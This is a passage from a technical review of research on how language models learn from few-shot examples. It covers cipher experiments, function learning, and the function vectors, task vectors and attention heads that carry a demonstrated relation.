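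The model could do all of this without forming a rule, because the nearest-neighbour method works with any labels. The results with invented labels show that how the prompt pairs inputs with labels can determine the answer. Additive scoring doesn't allow for this effect, but the effect isn't enough to show that the model infers a function.

### Enciphered text

Pan and colleagues' measure of task learning also relies on meaningless labels. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, object that the inputs remain ordinary English, so a model can still recognise a film review and guess that the task is about sentiment. They instead applied a substitution cipher to the inputs, replacing some words in each prompt with others of similar frequency. A fixed cipher might replace "school" with "apple" every time, so a model could in principle work out the replacement, but it can't recover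 the original word under a random cipher, which picks a different replacement each time.

Any advantage of the fixed cipher over the random one must come from the consistency of the replacements. The table gives accuracy after 20 demonstrations for four open models, with the random cipher first and the fixed cipher second. In the first two tasks, the model judges the sentiment of film reviews and product reviews. In HellaSwag, it chooses the best continuation of a sentence from four options, and in WinoGrande, it chooses which of two nouns fills a gap.

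| Task (vocabulary replaced) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (50%) | 58.3, 63.1 | 69.0, 73.5 | 67.7, 72.7 | 70.5, 74.2 |
| Product reviews (60%) | 64.7, 72.3 | 72.6, 77.9 | 77.2, 80.2 | 80.8, 85.0 |
| HellaSwag (30%) | 29.7, 31.9 | 52.8, 62.3 | 25.9, 26.1 | 37.1, 36.6 |
| WinoGrande (10%) | 53.7, 55.5 | 61.3, 62.5 | 53.4, 53.1 | 63.5, 63.5 |

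On both sets of reviews, every model was three to eight points more accurate with the fixed cipher than with the other. The gains on the other two tasks were mostly small, though Qwen gained 9.5 points on HellaSwag. For Llama on product reviews, the fixed cipher's advantage grew from 4.7 points with five demonstrations to 10.1 with 50. A version of Llama with 70 billion weights was more accurate under both ciphers, but the gap between them was no larger. With the fixed cipher, Llama's accuracy on product reviews fell smoothly as Fang and colleagues replaced more of the vocabulary, so Llama always did better on the original text.

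These gains seem to conflict with Llama 2's failure on Li and colleagues' altered inputs. The most likely explanation is that Fang and colleagues left at least 40 per cent of the vocabulary intact. They expected the task to become nearly unsolvable when almost every word is replaced, and Llama's advantage was largest when about half the vocabulary was replaced. They also picked demonstrations that contained the query's replaced words, which made the prompt more likely to include the evidence the model needed.

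That choice means a model could succeed without deciphering the substitution. If "today" replaces "love" throughout the prompt, a model could learn from the examples that reviews containing "today" tend to be labeled "positive" and label the query accordingly, without connecting "today" with "love". HellaSwag allows a different shortcut. In one published example, "titled" replaces "piano" in both the question and the correct option, so a model can match the two without recovering the original word.

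Fang and colleagues also used the logit lens on Llama 3.1 to look for signs of deciphering. They compared the ranks of the original word and its substitute in the vectors just before each replaced word. The substitute overtook the original in the deeper layers as the number of occurrences grew under the fixed cipher, but there was no trend under the random cipher. However, a word that keeps appearing in a prompt may become more probable for that reason alone, and only the fixed cipher repeats its substitutes. Distinguishing deciphering from repetition would require checking whether "apple" becomes more likely only where "school" would fit or everywhere in the text.

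### Functions of numbers

A mapping from numbers to numbers suits this question well because neither the query nor the correct output has to appear in the examples. When neither does, copying from the nearest example gives an approximate answer at best, while a model that has inferred the function can do better.

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, measured how close models come to the best possible prediction. They drew random functions from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel, $k$, specifies how strongly the outputs for two inputs are correlated, based on the distance between the inputs. Depending on the kernel, the functions can be smooth or jagged. The researchers gave three Qwen-3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, up to 49 noisy examples from a function and asked for the output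 at a new input.

If one knows the kernel, the best prediction is a weighted sum of the outputs seen so far:

$$\hat y=k_*^\top\,(K+\sigma_\epsilon^2 I)^{-1}\,y$$

Here $y$ is the list of outputs in the examples, $K$ contains the correlations among the examples, $k_*$ contains their correlations with the new input, and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise. Akata and colleagues used the error of this method as a lower bound. They used the expected error of repeating the nearest example's output as an upper bound for a model that only copies.

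The models' errors were well below the nearest-neighbour bound and generally approached the Gaussian-process bound as the number of examples grew. The 14-billion-parameter model did better than the smallest one, but the largest was not significantly better than the 14-billion-parameter model. For some of the less regular functions, the models beat the Gaussian-process bound after a few examples. No method can do that on average if the bound is exact, so it is better to treat the bound as a practical reference.

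The nearest-neighbour bound is easier to beat than it looks. Akata and colleagues give the functions a variance of 0.001 and the noise the same variance. When the nearest example is at distance $d$, the error from copying it has variance

$$V(d)=2\sigma_f^2+2\sigma_\epsilon^2-2k(d)$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the functions. The average size of a normally distributed error is $\sqrt{2V/\pi}$, although the paper's formula leaves out the root over $V$. Even when the nearest example has exactly the same input as the query, $V$ is 0.002 and the average error is 0.036, because both outputs contain noise. When the nearest example is far away, the error is 0.050. A predictor that ignores the input and always answers zero, the mean of the distribution, also has an average error of 0.036. On these settings, then, a model could beat the nearest-neighbour rule without learning anything about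 the function except that its outputs lie around zero.

Akata and colleagues also found no noticeable difference in error between functions with one input and functions with up to four. This is surprising if the models are learning the functions, because the same number of examples covers a four-dimensional range much more thinly. The result would make sense if the models were instead predicting values near the overall average.

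The learning curves are stronger evidence. Errors fell faster for smooth functions than for jagged ones, as they should if the models were using the relation between inputs and outputs. A predictor that ignored the inputs would do equally well on both. The models seem to have been fitting the functions at least approximately, but the curves don't show whether they formed a rule or blended the outputs of nearby examples, because the best method is itself a weighted sum of outputs from the prompt.

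### Following a rule and stating it

Linear functions leave less room for approximation, because two examples are enough to determine one. In *An Incomplete Loop*, Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024) gave models five examples of a function of the form $f(x)=ax+b$, with $a$ and $b$ drawn from the whole numbers between −20 and 20. If −10 gives −213 and 9 gives 167, the output rises by 380 while the input rises by 19, so $a$ is 20 and $b$ is −13. The output for 15 must be 287.

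When given examples, GPT-4-turbo, a leading model at the time, produced the exact output only 30 per cent of the time. When the prompt stated the function instead, it was right 96 per cent of the time. So it could do the arithmetic but had difficulty inferring the function from the examples.

Yet GPT-4-turbo could often find the rule when Liu and colleagues asked it to propose a function from the same kind of examples. The correlation between proposed and true values was 0.91 for $a$ and 0.85 for $b$. Its answers were also much better when it proposed several functions, chose the most plausible and then applied it than when it had to answer immediately.

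Whether GPT-3.5-turbo stated the right function for a set of examples had practically no correlation (0.0013) with whether it gave the right output from the examples alone. It sometimes gave the right output but stated the wrong function, and sometimes did the reverse.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in an invented language in which "lug" means "blue" and "bluf" means that the previous word repeats. GPT-4-turbo identified the meaning of "lug" 87 per cent of the time, while GPT-3.5-turbo identified that of "bluf" only 15 per cent of the time. In both models, identifying a word's meaning had little to do with correctly translating phrases that contained it. GPT-4-turbo translated better with its own, partly wrong, vocabulary than with the correct grammar. The exception was Kalamang, a real language with fewer than 200 speakers, where correct word meanings correlated weakly with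 better translations.

A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it completes a few-shot prompt. If asked what the pairs in "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo" have in common, a model will answer that they are countries and their capitals, but it may have completed "Peru:" with "Lima" without using that rule. Failing to state a rule is also poor evidence that the model lacks one, because it might represent the rule in a form that it can apply but can't describe.

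### How reliable the learning is

The largest of these studies, *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025), argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, but that only experiments can show how well it generalises. The tasks came from formal languages, sets of strings defined by exact rules, so familiar word pairs were of little help. According to a summary published by DAIR.AI Academy, the study covered four models and nine families of task, with up to 100 demonstrations and 1.89 million predictions per model.

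According to the same summary, accuracy rose steadily with more demonstrations and usually peaked between 50 and 100. With enough demonstrations, the choice of model and the wording of the prompt made little difference, and replacing the instructions with a jumble of words eventually didn't reduce accuracy. At that point the models must have been getting the task from the examples, since the instructions no longer contained it.

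Peak accuracy also differed by up to 31 points between closely related tasks. Models scored about 94 per cent at recognising a pattern in a string but did poorly at reversing one. On about half of the tasks, simple methods such as decision trees and nearest neighbours beat the models' average. Accuracy fell when the test strings came from a different distribution from the demonstrations, especially when the models wrote out their reasoning. A model that had inferred the exact rule should have had less trouble with unfamiliar strings. De Wynter concludes that the models pick up regularities in the prompt and have limited ability to generalise to new tasks.

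Niu et al. (2025) similarly find in *Illusion or Algorithm?* that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but doesn't amount to running an independent symbolic algorithm.

### From invented mappings back to capitals

These experiments show that language models can use the pairing of inputs and outputs in a prompt to produce answers that no stored association supplies. An additive scorer therefore does not fully describe what they do.

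Models might still use word association to name capitals. A model that can learn an arbitrary mapping may not need to when word association already gives the right answer, just as someone who can work out 7 × 8 by repeated addition will usually remember that it is 56. The number of examples required suggests that the two cases differ. Llama 2 was near chance on arbitrary labels after a few demonstrations and needed many more to do well, while a few are typically enough for a familiar relation. A model probably completes "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:" with "Lima" by a different process from the one it uses to learn arbitrary labels.

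However, speed alone doesn't favour association, because a model that infers functions could also learn familiar relations quickly. If it already represents "capital of" from its training, it only has to select that relation, and two examples may be enough. On the Bayesian view, an arbitrary relation needs much more evidence than a familiar one because it starts with almost no prior probability, while the familiar one's is high.

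Failures on invented tasks are weak evidence against the view that models complete country-capital examples by applying a "capital of" function. That view requires a model to select and apply a function it already has, while ciphers and random labels test whether it can build a new one. A model could do badly at ciphers and at fitting straight lines but still have a representation of "capital of" that it applies to every country.

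## A vector that carries the demonstrated relation

If a model represents "capital of" separately from the examples, an experimenter should be able to copy that representation from a prompt with examples into one without any. The model should then complete "Peru:" with "Lima". In October 2023, two groups, including Todd and colleagues, reported that this works for many relations.

Todd and colleagues first averaged the residual stream at the last position over many antonym prompts and added the average to a run that had no examples. With the average added, GPT-J gave the opposite of 24.3 per cent of new words. That average contains everything the model computes at that position, so they then looked for the attention heads that supply the useful part.

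### From attention heads to a function vector

The method starts with 100 prompts for one relation, each with ten demonstrations and a query that the model answers correctly. Todd and colleagues average each attention head's output at the last position across these prompts. The prompts end in different queries, so averaging removes most of what is specific to any one query, such as Peru or Kenya, and keeps what the prompts have in common.

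To find out which heads matter, they shuffle the answers in the demonstrations, as in "France: Tokyo, Japan: Paris", which makes the right answer less likely. They run the model on the shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, replace one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and measure how much probability the right answer $y$ gains:

$$\text{effect}(\ell,j)=f(\tilde p\mid a_{\ell j}:=\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y]-f(\tilde p)[y]$$

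Here $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability of $y$, and $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ for relation $t$. They average this effect over many relations (18 for GPT-J) and rank the heads. Even the most influential head in GPT-J raises the probability of the right answer by only about 0.05.

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the top-ranked heads, a set called $\mathcal A$:

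$$v_t=\sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal A}\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

$\mathcal A$ contains 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in the largest Llama 2. Each model's set is the same for every relation, so the vectors for capitals and antonyms differ only in what those heads produce on average. Todd and colleagues then add the vector to the residual stream at the last position of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J).

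The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tense and plurals. GPT-NeoX is an open model from 2022 with 20 billion weights.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
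| Llama 2 70B | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

These percentages cover only the queries that the model had already answered correctly with ten intact examples. The vector therefore reproduces 57.5 per cent of GPT-J's few-shot successes, and accuracy on all queries would be lower. The vector's effect was much the same when Todd and colleagues included the queries the model had got wrong.

Prompts without examples are a harder test than shuffled prompts, because Todd and colleagues chose the heads for their effect on shuffled prompts. On 34 further tasks, the vectors raised accuracy without examples to 46.1 per cent in GPT-J and 74.2 per cent in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, they had little effect on a few tasks, including synonyms and matching athletes with their sports.

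### The vector in ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues also added the vectors to GPT-J as it continued ordinary sentences, at the end of the given text and again at each word the model generated. For capitals, they counted a success if the right city appeared within ten tokens.

| Start of the sentence | GPT-J | With the capitals vector |
|---|---|---|
| A couple of years ago I visited [country], and | 3.9 | 56.7 |
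| If you ever travel to [country], you have to visit | 23.2 | 70.4 |
| When you think of [country], | 7.4 | 72.4 |

GPT-J normally mentioned Soviet-era typewriters after a sentence about visiting Belarus, but with the vector it continued "I was in Minsk". None of these sentences resembles a list of pairs, so the vector's effect is not limited to continuing lists.

The antonym vector could even make GPT-J produce an antonym when the prompt specified a synonym. After "The word injure can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J wrote "harm" without the vector and "heal" with it. Across many words, GPT-J completed this sentence with an antonym 2.4 per cent of the time without the vector and 52.7 per cent with it.

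The English-to-French vector sometimes made GPT-J translate the requested word and then continue writing in French, which went beyond what the examples demonstrated. The vector may represent something closer to "write in French" than to "translate this word", which raises the question of how specific the other vectors are.

### Task vectors

Hendel and colleagues use a simpler procedure. They write each example pair with an arrow, as in "France → Paris", and end the prompt with an unrelated query and an arrow. They save the whole residual stream at that last arrow, in one layer. They then run the model on the real query without examples, replacing the vector at the arrow after the query with the saved one. In later layers, the model has to get information about the real query from the query's own position.

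They tested 18 tasks on seven open models with up to 30 billion weights, and used separate data to choose the best layer for each model. With task vectors, the models kept about 80 to 90 per cent of their few-shot accuracy, while their accuracy with neither examples nor a vector was 10 to 20 per cent. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage correct with no examples, with the task vector and with examples. These percentages include queries that the model got wrong with examples.

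| Task | GPT-J | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 19, 72, 80 | 28, 82, 80 | 17, 84, 86 |
| Next letter | 16, 100, 86 | 3, 94, 88 | 31, 100, 94 |
| Previous letter | 10, 36, 42 | 4, 52, 53 | 5, 34, 50 |
| Last letter in a list | 24, 64, 100 | 3, 100, 100 | 7, 70, 92 |

The model performs almost as well on capitals with one vector as with the full set of examples, but it performs badly on previous letters with either.

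Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector for one task into a prompt that demonstrated another. With examples that gave the past tense and a vector for "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time. With examples that gave the next letter and a vector for capitalising, it capitalised the letter 77 per cent of the time. With examples that picked the last letter in a list and a vector for picking the first, it picked the first letter 78 per cent of the time.

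The result for lists may be weaker evidence than it looks. It seems the strongest of the three because both tasks draw their answers from the same letters, but the three LLaMA models picked the first letter 77 to 96 per cent of the time even with no examples and no vector. The inserted vector might only have erased the effect of the examples, leaving the model to pick the first letter by default. The opposite change, from first to last, is more informative. LLaMA 7B picked the last letter 3 per cent of the time on its own and 100 per cent of the time with the vector for that task.

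### Whether the vector only promotes capitals

The association account could still be correct even if all the results on capitals hold. The vector might raise the scores of all capitals, and this general effect combined with the word "Peru" would produce "Lima". This is plausible because the vector is averaged over prompts, and the prompts about Peru, Kenya and Norway all have a capital as their answer.

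Todd and colleagues applied the logit lens to their vectors, and much of the output fitted this reading. The top words for the capitals vector were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". The plurals vector gave plural nouns, and the past-tense vector gave past-tense verbs. But the antonym vector gave words about opposition, such as "counterpart" and "negate", and the English-to-French vector gave mostly fragments that aren't French words.

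The task vectors for capitals varied between models. In LLaMA 13B, the top words included "capital", "cities" and "administrative" as well as "Paris" and "Madrid". Hendel and colleagues take such words as a sign that the vector describes the task. In Pythia 12B, the list was mostly single letters and short words such as "the" and "in".

To test whether the output words explain the effect, Todd and colleagues built new vectors from the word lists alone. If $D(v)$ is the list of word probabilities that the logit lens gives for a vector $v$, and $Q_k$ is the same list cut down to its top $k$ words, the rebuilt vector is

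$$\hat v_k=\arg\min_v\ \mathrm{CE}\bigl(Q_k,\,D(v)\bigr)$$

where CE, the cross-entropy, measures how poorly the two lists match. The table gives accuracy without examples for the original vector and for vectors rebuilt from the top 100 words and from the whole vocabulary.

| Task | Original | Top 100 words | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capitalising a word | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
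| Capitals | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English to French | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Past tense | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Plurals | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

With 100 words, the capitals vector keeps about 70 per cent of its effect and the antonym vector about 10 per cent. Promoting likely answers therefore accounts for much of the capitals vector's effect and very little of the antonym vector's. This makes sense, because few capitals are strongly associated with Peru, so promoting capitals in general helps a model find the right one, whereas promoting adjectives that have an opposite doesn't help it get from "big" to "small".

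The last column is harder to interpret. Using more of the word list halves the accuracy for capitals, though it should help if the list explained the effect. Both figures for capitals also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 18.5 and 15.1 points.

This column is weak evidence for a mathematical reason. The whole list has about 50,000 probabilities and the vector has only a few thousand numbers, so a perfect match to the list would normally reproduce the vector's direction exactly. Only its length would be lost, because the final conversion to word scores discards it. The rebuilt vector's low accuracy therefore can't show that the original contains information missing from the list. It more likely reflects an imperfect match or the wrong length.

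### Evidence from individual countries

A better test is to look at which words become more likely when the vector is added. If the vector only promotes capitals, it should add the same amount to a given word's score for every country. For each of two countries, Todd and colleagues list the five largest gains in log probability, along with the gains of the vector's own top words. For a capital outside the top five, the table gives the fifth-largest gain as an upper limit. The figure for Pretoria is for its first token, "Pret".

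| Word | Gain when the query is South Africa | Gain when the query is Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Pretoria | 4.7 | at most 3.8 |
| Damascus | at most 3.7 | 4.9 |
| London | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Moscow | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Paris | 1.0 | 2.1 |

No additive scorer can produce these figures. Pretoria gained at least 1.0 more than Damascus when the query was South Africa, and at least 1.1 less when it was Syria. If the vector added a fixed amount to each word's score whatever the query, the difference between Pretoria's gain and Damascus's would be the same for both countries.

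The effect of the vector therefore depends on the query, as the function account requires. But the vector also promotes Johannesburg, Durban, Raqqa and Aleppo almost as much as the capitals, with gains between 3.8 and 4.2. It seems to promote cities in the right country, with the capital slightly ahead, so it may represent something less specific than "capital of". These examples also cover only two countries, which Todd and colleagues chose as illustrations.

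Todd and colleagues give another argument against the output-set reading. The vectors work best when added to the early and middle layers, and have almost no effect when added about two thirds of the way through the model or later. A vector that directly raised the scores of capitals should work at least as well near the end, where the model turns its residual stream into word scores. They conclude that the vector triggers a computation in the layers that follow.

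The late drop could also occur because the vector is too small relative to the residual stream. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to make Google's Gemma 3 models perform tasks without examples. It suggests this is because the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a vector may need scaling up to have an effect in later layers. The same explanation could apply to GPT-J and Llama 2, unless scaled-up vectors also fail in their late layers.

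### Vectors in newer models

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each vector is the difference between the average residual stream in 15 prompts with examples and in 15 without. Nadaf tried a range of layers and strengths and reported the best result for each task.

Some of these vectors worked more than 90 per cent of the time for past tense, plurals and translation into Spanish. Yet on average, only 0.3 to 3.5 per cent of the top 50 words that the logit lens found in a vector were correct answers to any query. So a vector can trigger a task without visibly promoting the task's possible answers. This evidence is weaker because the most effective layers were early ones, where the logit lens often misses information that is there.

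Nadaf's main example is capitals in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. He reports 88 per cent accuracy when a vector is added at layer 4, but an average of 66.5 per cent over eight wordings. Without the vector, the logit lens ranked the right capital among the top ten words at most 5.6 per cent of the time, at the last layer. He concludes that the vector works through information that the lens can't decode.

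A difference in scoring probably explains much of this gap. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's prediction for the next token. Nadaf counted an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first five tokens the model wrote, so the model could write something else before the capital and still be scored correct. His test prompts also named the relation, in forms such as "capital(Peru) =". These tests show that vectors still affect answers in newer models, but not whether a vector can supply a relation that the prompt leaves out.

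### Next and previous

The output-set reading is less plausible for tasks that share their outputs. Todd and colleagues extracted one vector from examples that gave the next item in a sequence, such as weekdays, months, letters or numbers, and another from examples that gave the previous item. The table shows GPT-J's answers to seven queries given without examples.

| Query | No vector | Next-item vector | Previous-item vector |
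|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Sunday | Monday | Saturday |
| Monday | Tuesday | Tuesday | Sunday |
| December | December | January | November |
| January | January | February | December |
| z | z | a | y |
| seven | eight | eight | six |
| 21 | I don't know | 22 | 20 |

All 14 answers with a vector are correct, including those that wrap around from December to January and from "z" to "a". In GPT-J and all three sizes of Llama 2, adding either vector also raised average accuracy well above the level without examples.

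Todd and colleagues use tasks like these to argue that a function vector isn't a word-vector offset. If adding $v$ to "Monday" gives "Tuesday", then adding it seven times must lead back to "Monday":

$$w+7v=w$$

This is possible only if $v$ is zero. They make the same argument about antonyms, where two additions must return to the starting word.

The argument rules out an exact offset but not association in general. "Big" and "small" occur together so often that a vector slightly favouring opposites might be enough to produce one from the other. A vector for "next weekday" might only strengthen an existing tendency to produce "Tuesday" after "Monday". Testing both tasks is more informative than testing either alone, because no additive scorer can follow both relations for all seven weekdays.

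The table includes only two of the seven weekdays, and the published accuracy covers weekdays, months, letters and numbers together, so these results don't strictly rule out an additive scorer. Still, ordinary word association explains the answers poorly, because it doesn't account for why the next-item vector favours Monday over Saturday and the other vector does the reverse.

Hendel and colleagues' list task supports the same conclusion. A letter can come first in one list and last in another, so a fixed preference among letters couldn't make LLaMA 7B pick the last letter every time unless all the lists were in alphabetical order. But the model copies its answer from the prompt and doesn't have to recall a stored fact.

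### Adding relations together

If vectors represent relations, it may be possible to build a vector for a new task out of the parts of others. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They had one vector for copying the first item (Italy), one for copying the last (France) and one for giving the capital of the first (Rome). To get the capital of the last (Paris), they computed

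$$v_{\text{last capital}}=v_{\text{last copy}}+v_{\text{first capital}}-v_{\text{first copy}}$$

In GPT-J, the sum gave the right capital 60 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a vector extracted directly from examples of the task and 32 per cent for ten examples in the prompt. The model could therefore do the task much better than its few-shot accuracy suggested.

The output-set reading has trouble explaining this. Both copying vectors promote countries, so subtracting one from the other should leave only the difference between "first" and "last", which is about where to look in the list and has no output set of its own. A useful comparison would be the first-capital vector by itself, which might sometimes produce the last country's capital because that country is nearest to the answer.

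The table shows how composition varied by task and model. Each cell gives the percentage correct with ten examples, with the task's own vector, and with the sum.

| Task on the last item | GPT-J | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 32, 15, 60 | 86, 73, 37 | 81, 91, 94 |
| Capitalise | 91, 64, 76 | 94, 63, 70 | 99, 93, 95 |
| Past tense | 89, 18, 29 | 96, 22, 24 | 98, 93, 94 |
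| Plural | 90, 28, 29 | 89, 43, 53 | 98, 69, 69 |
| Antonym | 25, 2, 7 | 53, 26, 17 | 67, 43, 47 |
| English to French | 45, 16, 6 | 75, 32, 12 | 84, 13, 17 |

The summed vector fails at translation in all three models, even though Llama 2 70B gets 84 per cent right with examples. The vector extracted directly from translation examples also fails, so addition is not the only problem. Addition fails most clearly for capitals in Llama 2 13B, where the task's own vector scores 73 per cent and the summed vector scores 37 per cent.

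Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works when one part of a task selects a word and another transforms it, because different mechanisms in the model may handle the two steps. If so, the success with capitals supports the idea that the model represents the transformation separately from its input, although results from the 13-billion-weight model show that the separation isn't always clean.

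### Where one vector is not enough

Dong and colleagues tested their conjecture that a task vector acts like a single blended example. On questions of factual knowledge, LLaMA 13B scored 68.8 per cent with a task vector and no examples, and 69.5 per cent with one real example. But on grammar tasks such as tenses and plurals, it scored 85.2 per cent with the vector and 56.2 per cent with one example. A blend of ten examples may be more useful than any one of them. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* likewise finds that a prompt's function vector is close to a sum of parts from the individual examples.

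If the conjecture is right, the vector contains a mixture of the demonstrated answers. This would explain why the logit lens often decodes a vector for "capital of" into the names of capitals, even if the vector also represents how capitals relate to countries.

Dong and colleagues also confirmed, for most of the tasks they tried on LLaMA 7B, that a single vector fails when a task combines a mapping with its inverse. A vector for converting letters to upper case was right 91 per cent of the time, and one for lower case 99 per cent. When the examples mixed the two directions, the vector was right 55 per cent of the time, while the model was still always right when given the examples themselves. With the vector, the model usually produced the correct letter but chose its case more or less at random.

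Mixing singular-to-plural with plural-to-singular had a similar effect: the vector scored 51 per cent and the examples 76 per cent. Antonyms were an exception, at 73 and 83 per cent, which the theory allows when words have vectors that point in opposite directions. In the other cases, the model must get some of what it needs from the examples in a form that a single vector at the last position doesn't capture.

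Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested the limits of these vectors on whole sentences. They used GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, an open model from 2025. In one task, the model had to find the negating word in a sentence such as "I do not call customer service often". In another, it had to identify the negation's scope, the words it applies to, which in this sentence are "call customer service often". They tried function vectors and task vectors on queries that the model had answered correctly with ten examples.

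The vectors reproduced about 90 per cent of GPT-J's few-shot successes at finding the negating word, and 80 per cent of Qwen's. For scope, they reproduced between 0 and 50 per cent, depending on the model and the form of the answer. Task vectors generally did better on scope than function vectors.

The success with negating words is weak evidence that the models represent a relation. The only negating words in the sentences were "not", "no" and "n't", and always answering "not" would be right 64.7 per cent of the time. With ten examples, GPT-J scored 62.0 per cent and Qwen 64.3, so neither did better than that. A vector that only promoted "not" could reproduce most of their correct answers.

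The vectors did worst on scope, where the model had to copy out the negated part of a sentence and the task couldn't be reduced to a short list of answers in this way. One possible reason is that the answers were often several words long, while most earlier tests of these vectors used single words. Another is that GPT-J was hardly better at the task than a simple rule. It scored 56.9 per cent with ten examples, against 55.7 for always copying everything from the negating word onwards. Qwen scored 76.0 per cent, so it had picked up something about scope beyond the simple rule, but no vector reproduced more than about half of its correct answers.

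## How the examples build the relation signal and how abstract it is

A function vector can replace a set of demonstrations, but besides the relation, it may contain traces of the wording, format and examples in the prompt it came from. A relation signal is abstract to the extent that it stays the same when these change. A fully abstract signal for "capital of" would be the same after "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo" as after "Kenya: Nairobi, Norway: Oslo". It also wouldn't change if the prompt were in French or took the form of a multiple-choice quiz.

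The function account requires only some of this abstraction. The model must use the same representation for every country, whichever countries the prompt lists. But it could use one representation of "capital of" for lists and another for quizzes, and each would still represent a function from countries to cities.

### Why copying is not enough

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, suggested that most in-context learning might come from induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat". The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token to the next position. At the second "cat", the induction head can then find "sat" because its position holds the information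 that "cat" came just before. This works on random strings too, so it doesn't rely on word pairs stored during training.

Exact copying can't produce "Lima", because neither "Peru" nor "Lima" occurs earlier in the prompt. At the last colon, an induction head would promote "Paris" and "Tokyo", the words that followed the earlier colons. Olsson and colleagues therefore proposed that similar heads in large models also complete patterns more loosely:

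$$[A^*][B^*]\dots[A]\to[B]$$

Here $A^*$ resembles $A$, and $B^*$ resembles $B$. The capitals prompt fits this pattern if $A^*$ is France, $B^*$ is Paris, $A$ is Peru and $B$ is Lima. But the pattern doesn't specify how the model gets from "Paris" to "Lima", and the function and association accounts differ on this step.

The main evidence was that in-context learning improved suddenly early in training, just as induction heads formed, and that a change to the architecture shifted both. However, Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. A model can improve on that measure by repeating names and phrases, without being able to do few-shot tasks. They also describe their evidence for large models as mostly correlational.

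### Which heads few-shot prompts depend on

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with the heads that supply function vectors in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). They studied 12 models from 2023 or earlier, with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. To score a head for induction, they showed the model the same 50 random tokens twice. The score is the share of attention that the head gives, on the second pass, to the token that followed the current one on the first pass. To score a head for function vectors, they used Todd and colleagues' test on shuffled prompts.

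The top 2 per cent of heads by function-vector score were mostly not the top 2 per cent by induction score. Seven models had no overlap between the two groups, and the others had an overlap of 5 to 15 per cent. But the scores are related. In most models, a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

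Yin and Steinhardt tested which heads matter by replacing the outputs of chosen heads with their averages across tasks, which removes what those heads contribute to a particular prompt. They measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks that they had not used to score the heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads.

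That last effect mostly disappeared when they spared the induction heads that were also among the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the remaining induction heads did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads that were not strong induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more in models with over 345 million weights, which helps explain why the earlier work reached a different conclusion.

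The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because their score measures an effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only an attention pattern on random text. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing doesn't remove this advantage. The finding about induction heads is more informative, because it means large models can do few-shot tasks without most of their exact-copying heads.

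Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads of seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy may help heads develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, the heads might do both jobs, with their induction scores falling as their attention spreads to other uses. They consider this less likely because heads with low induction scores also matter for few-shot accuracy.

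Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads did. So something other than mature function-vector heads must have produced the first improvements.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to encourage induction heads by training models with up to a billion weights on ordinary text mixed with short random sequences that repeat. The repeated sequences increased induction activity but didn't reliably improve few-shot performance. At a billion weights, the model trained only on ordinary text did best on simple word tasks. Yet removing the strongest induction heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing random ones. Some of those heads may also have been function-vector heads, which would make the result consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's.

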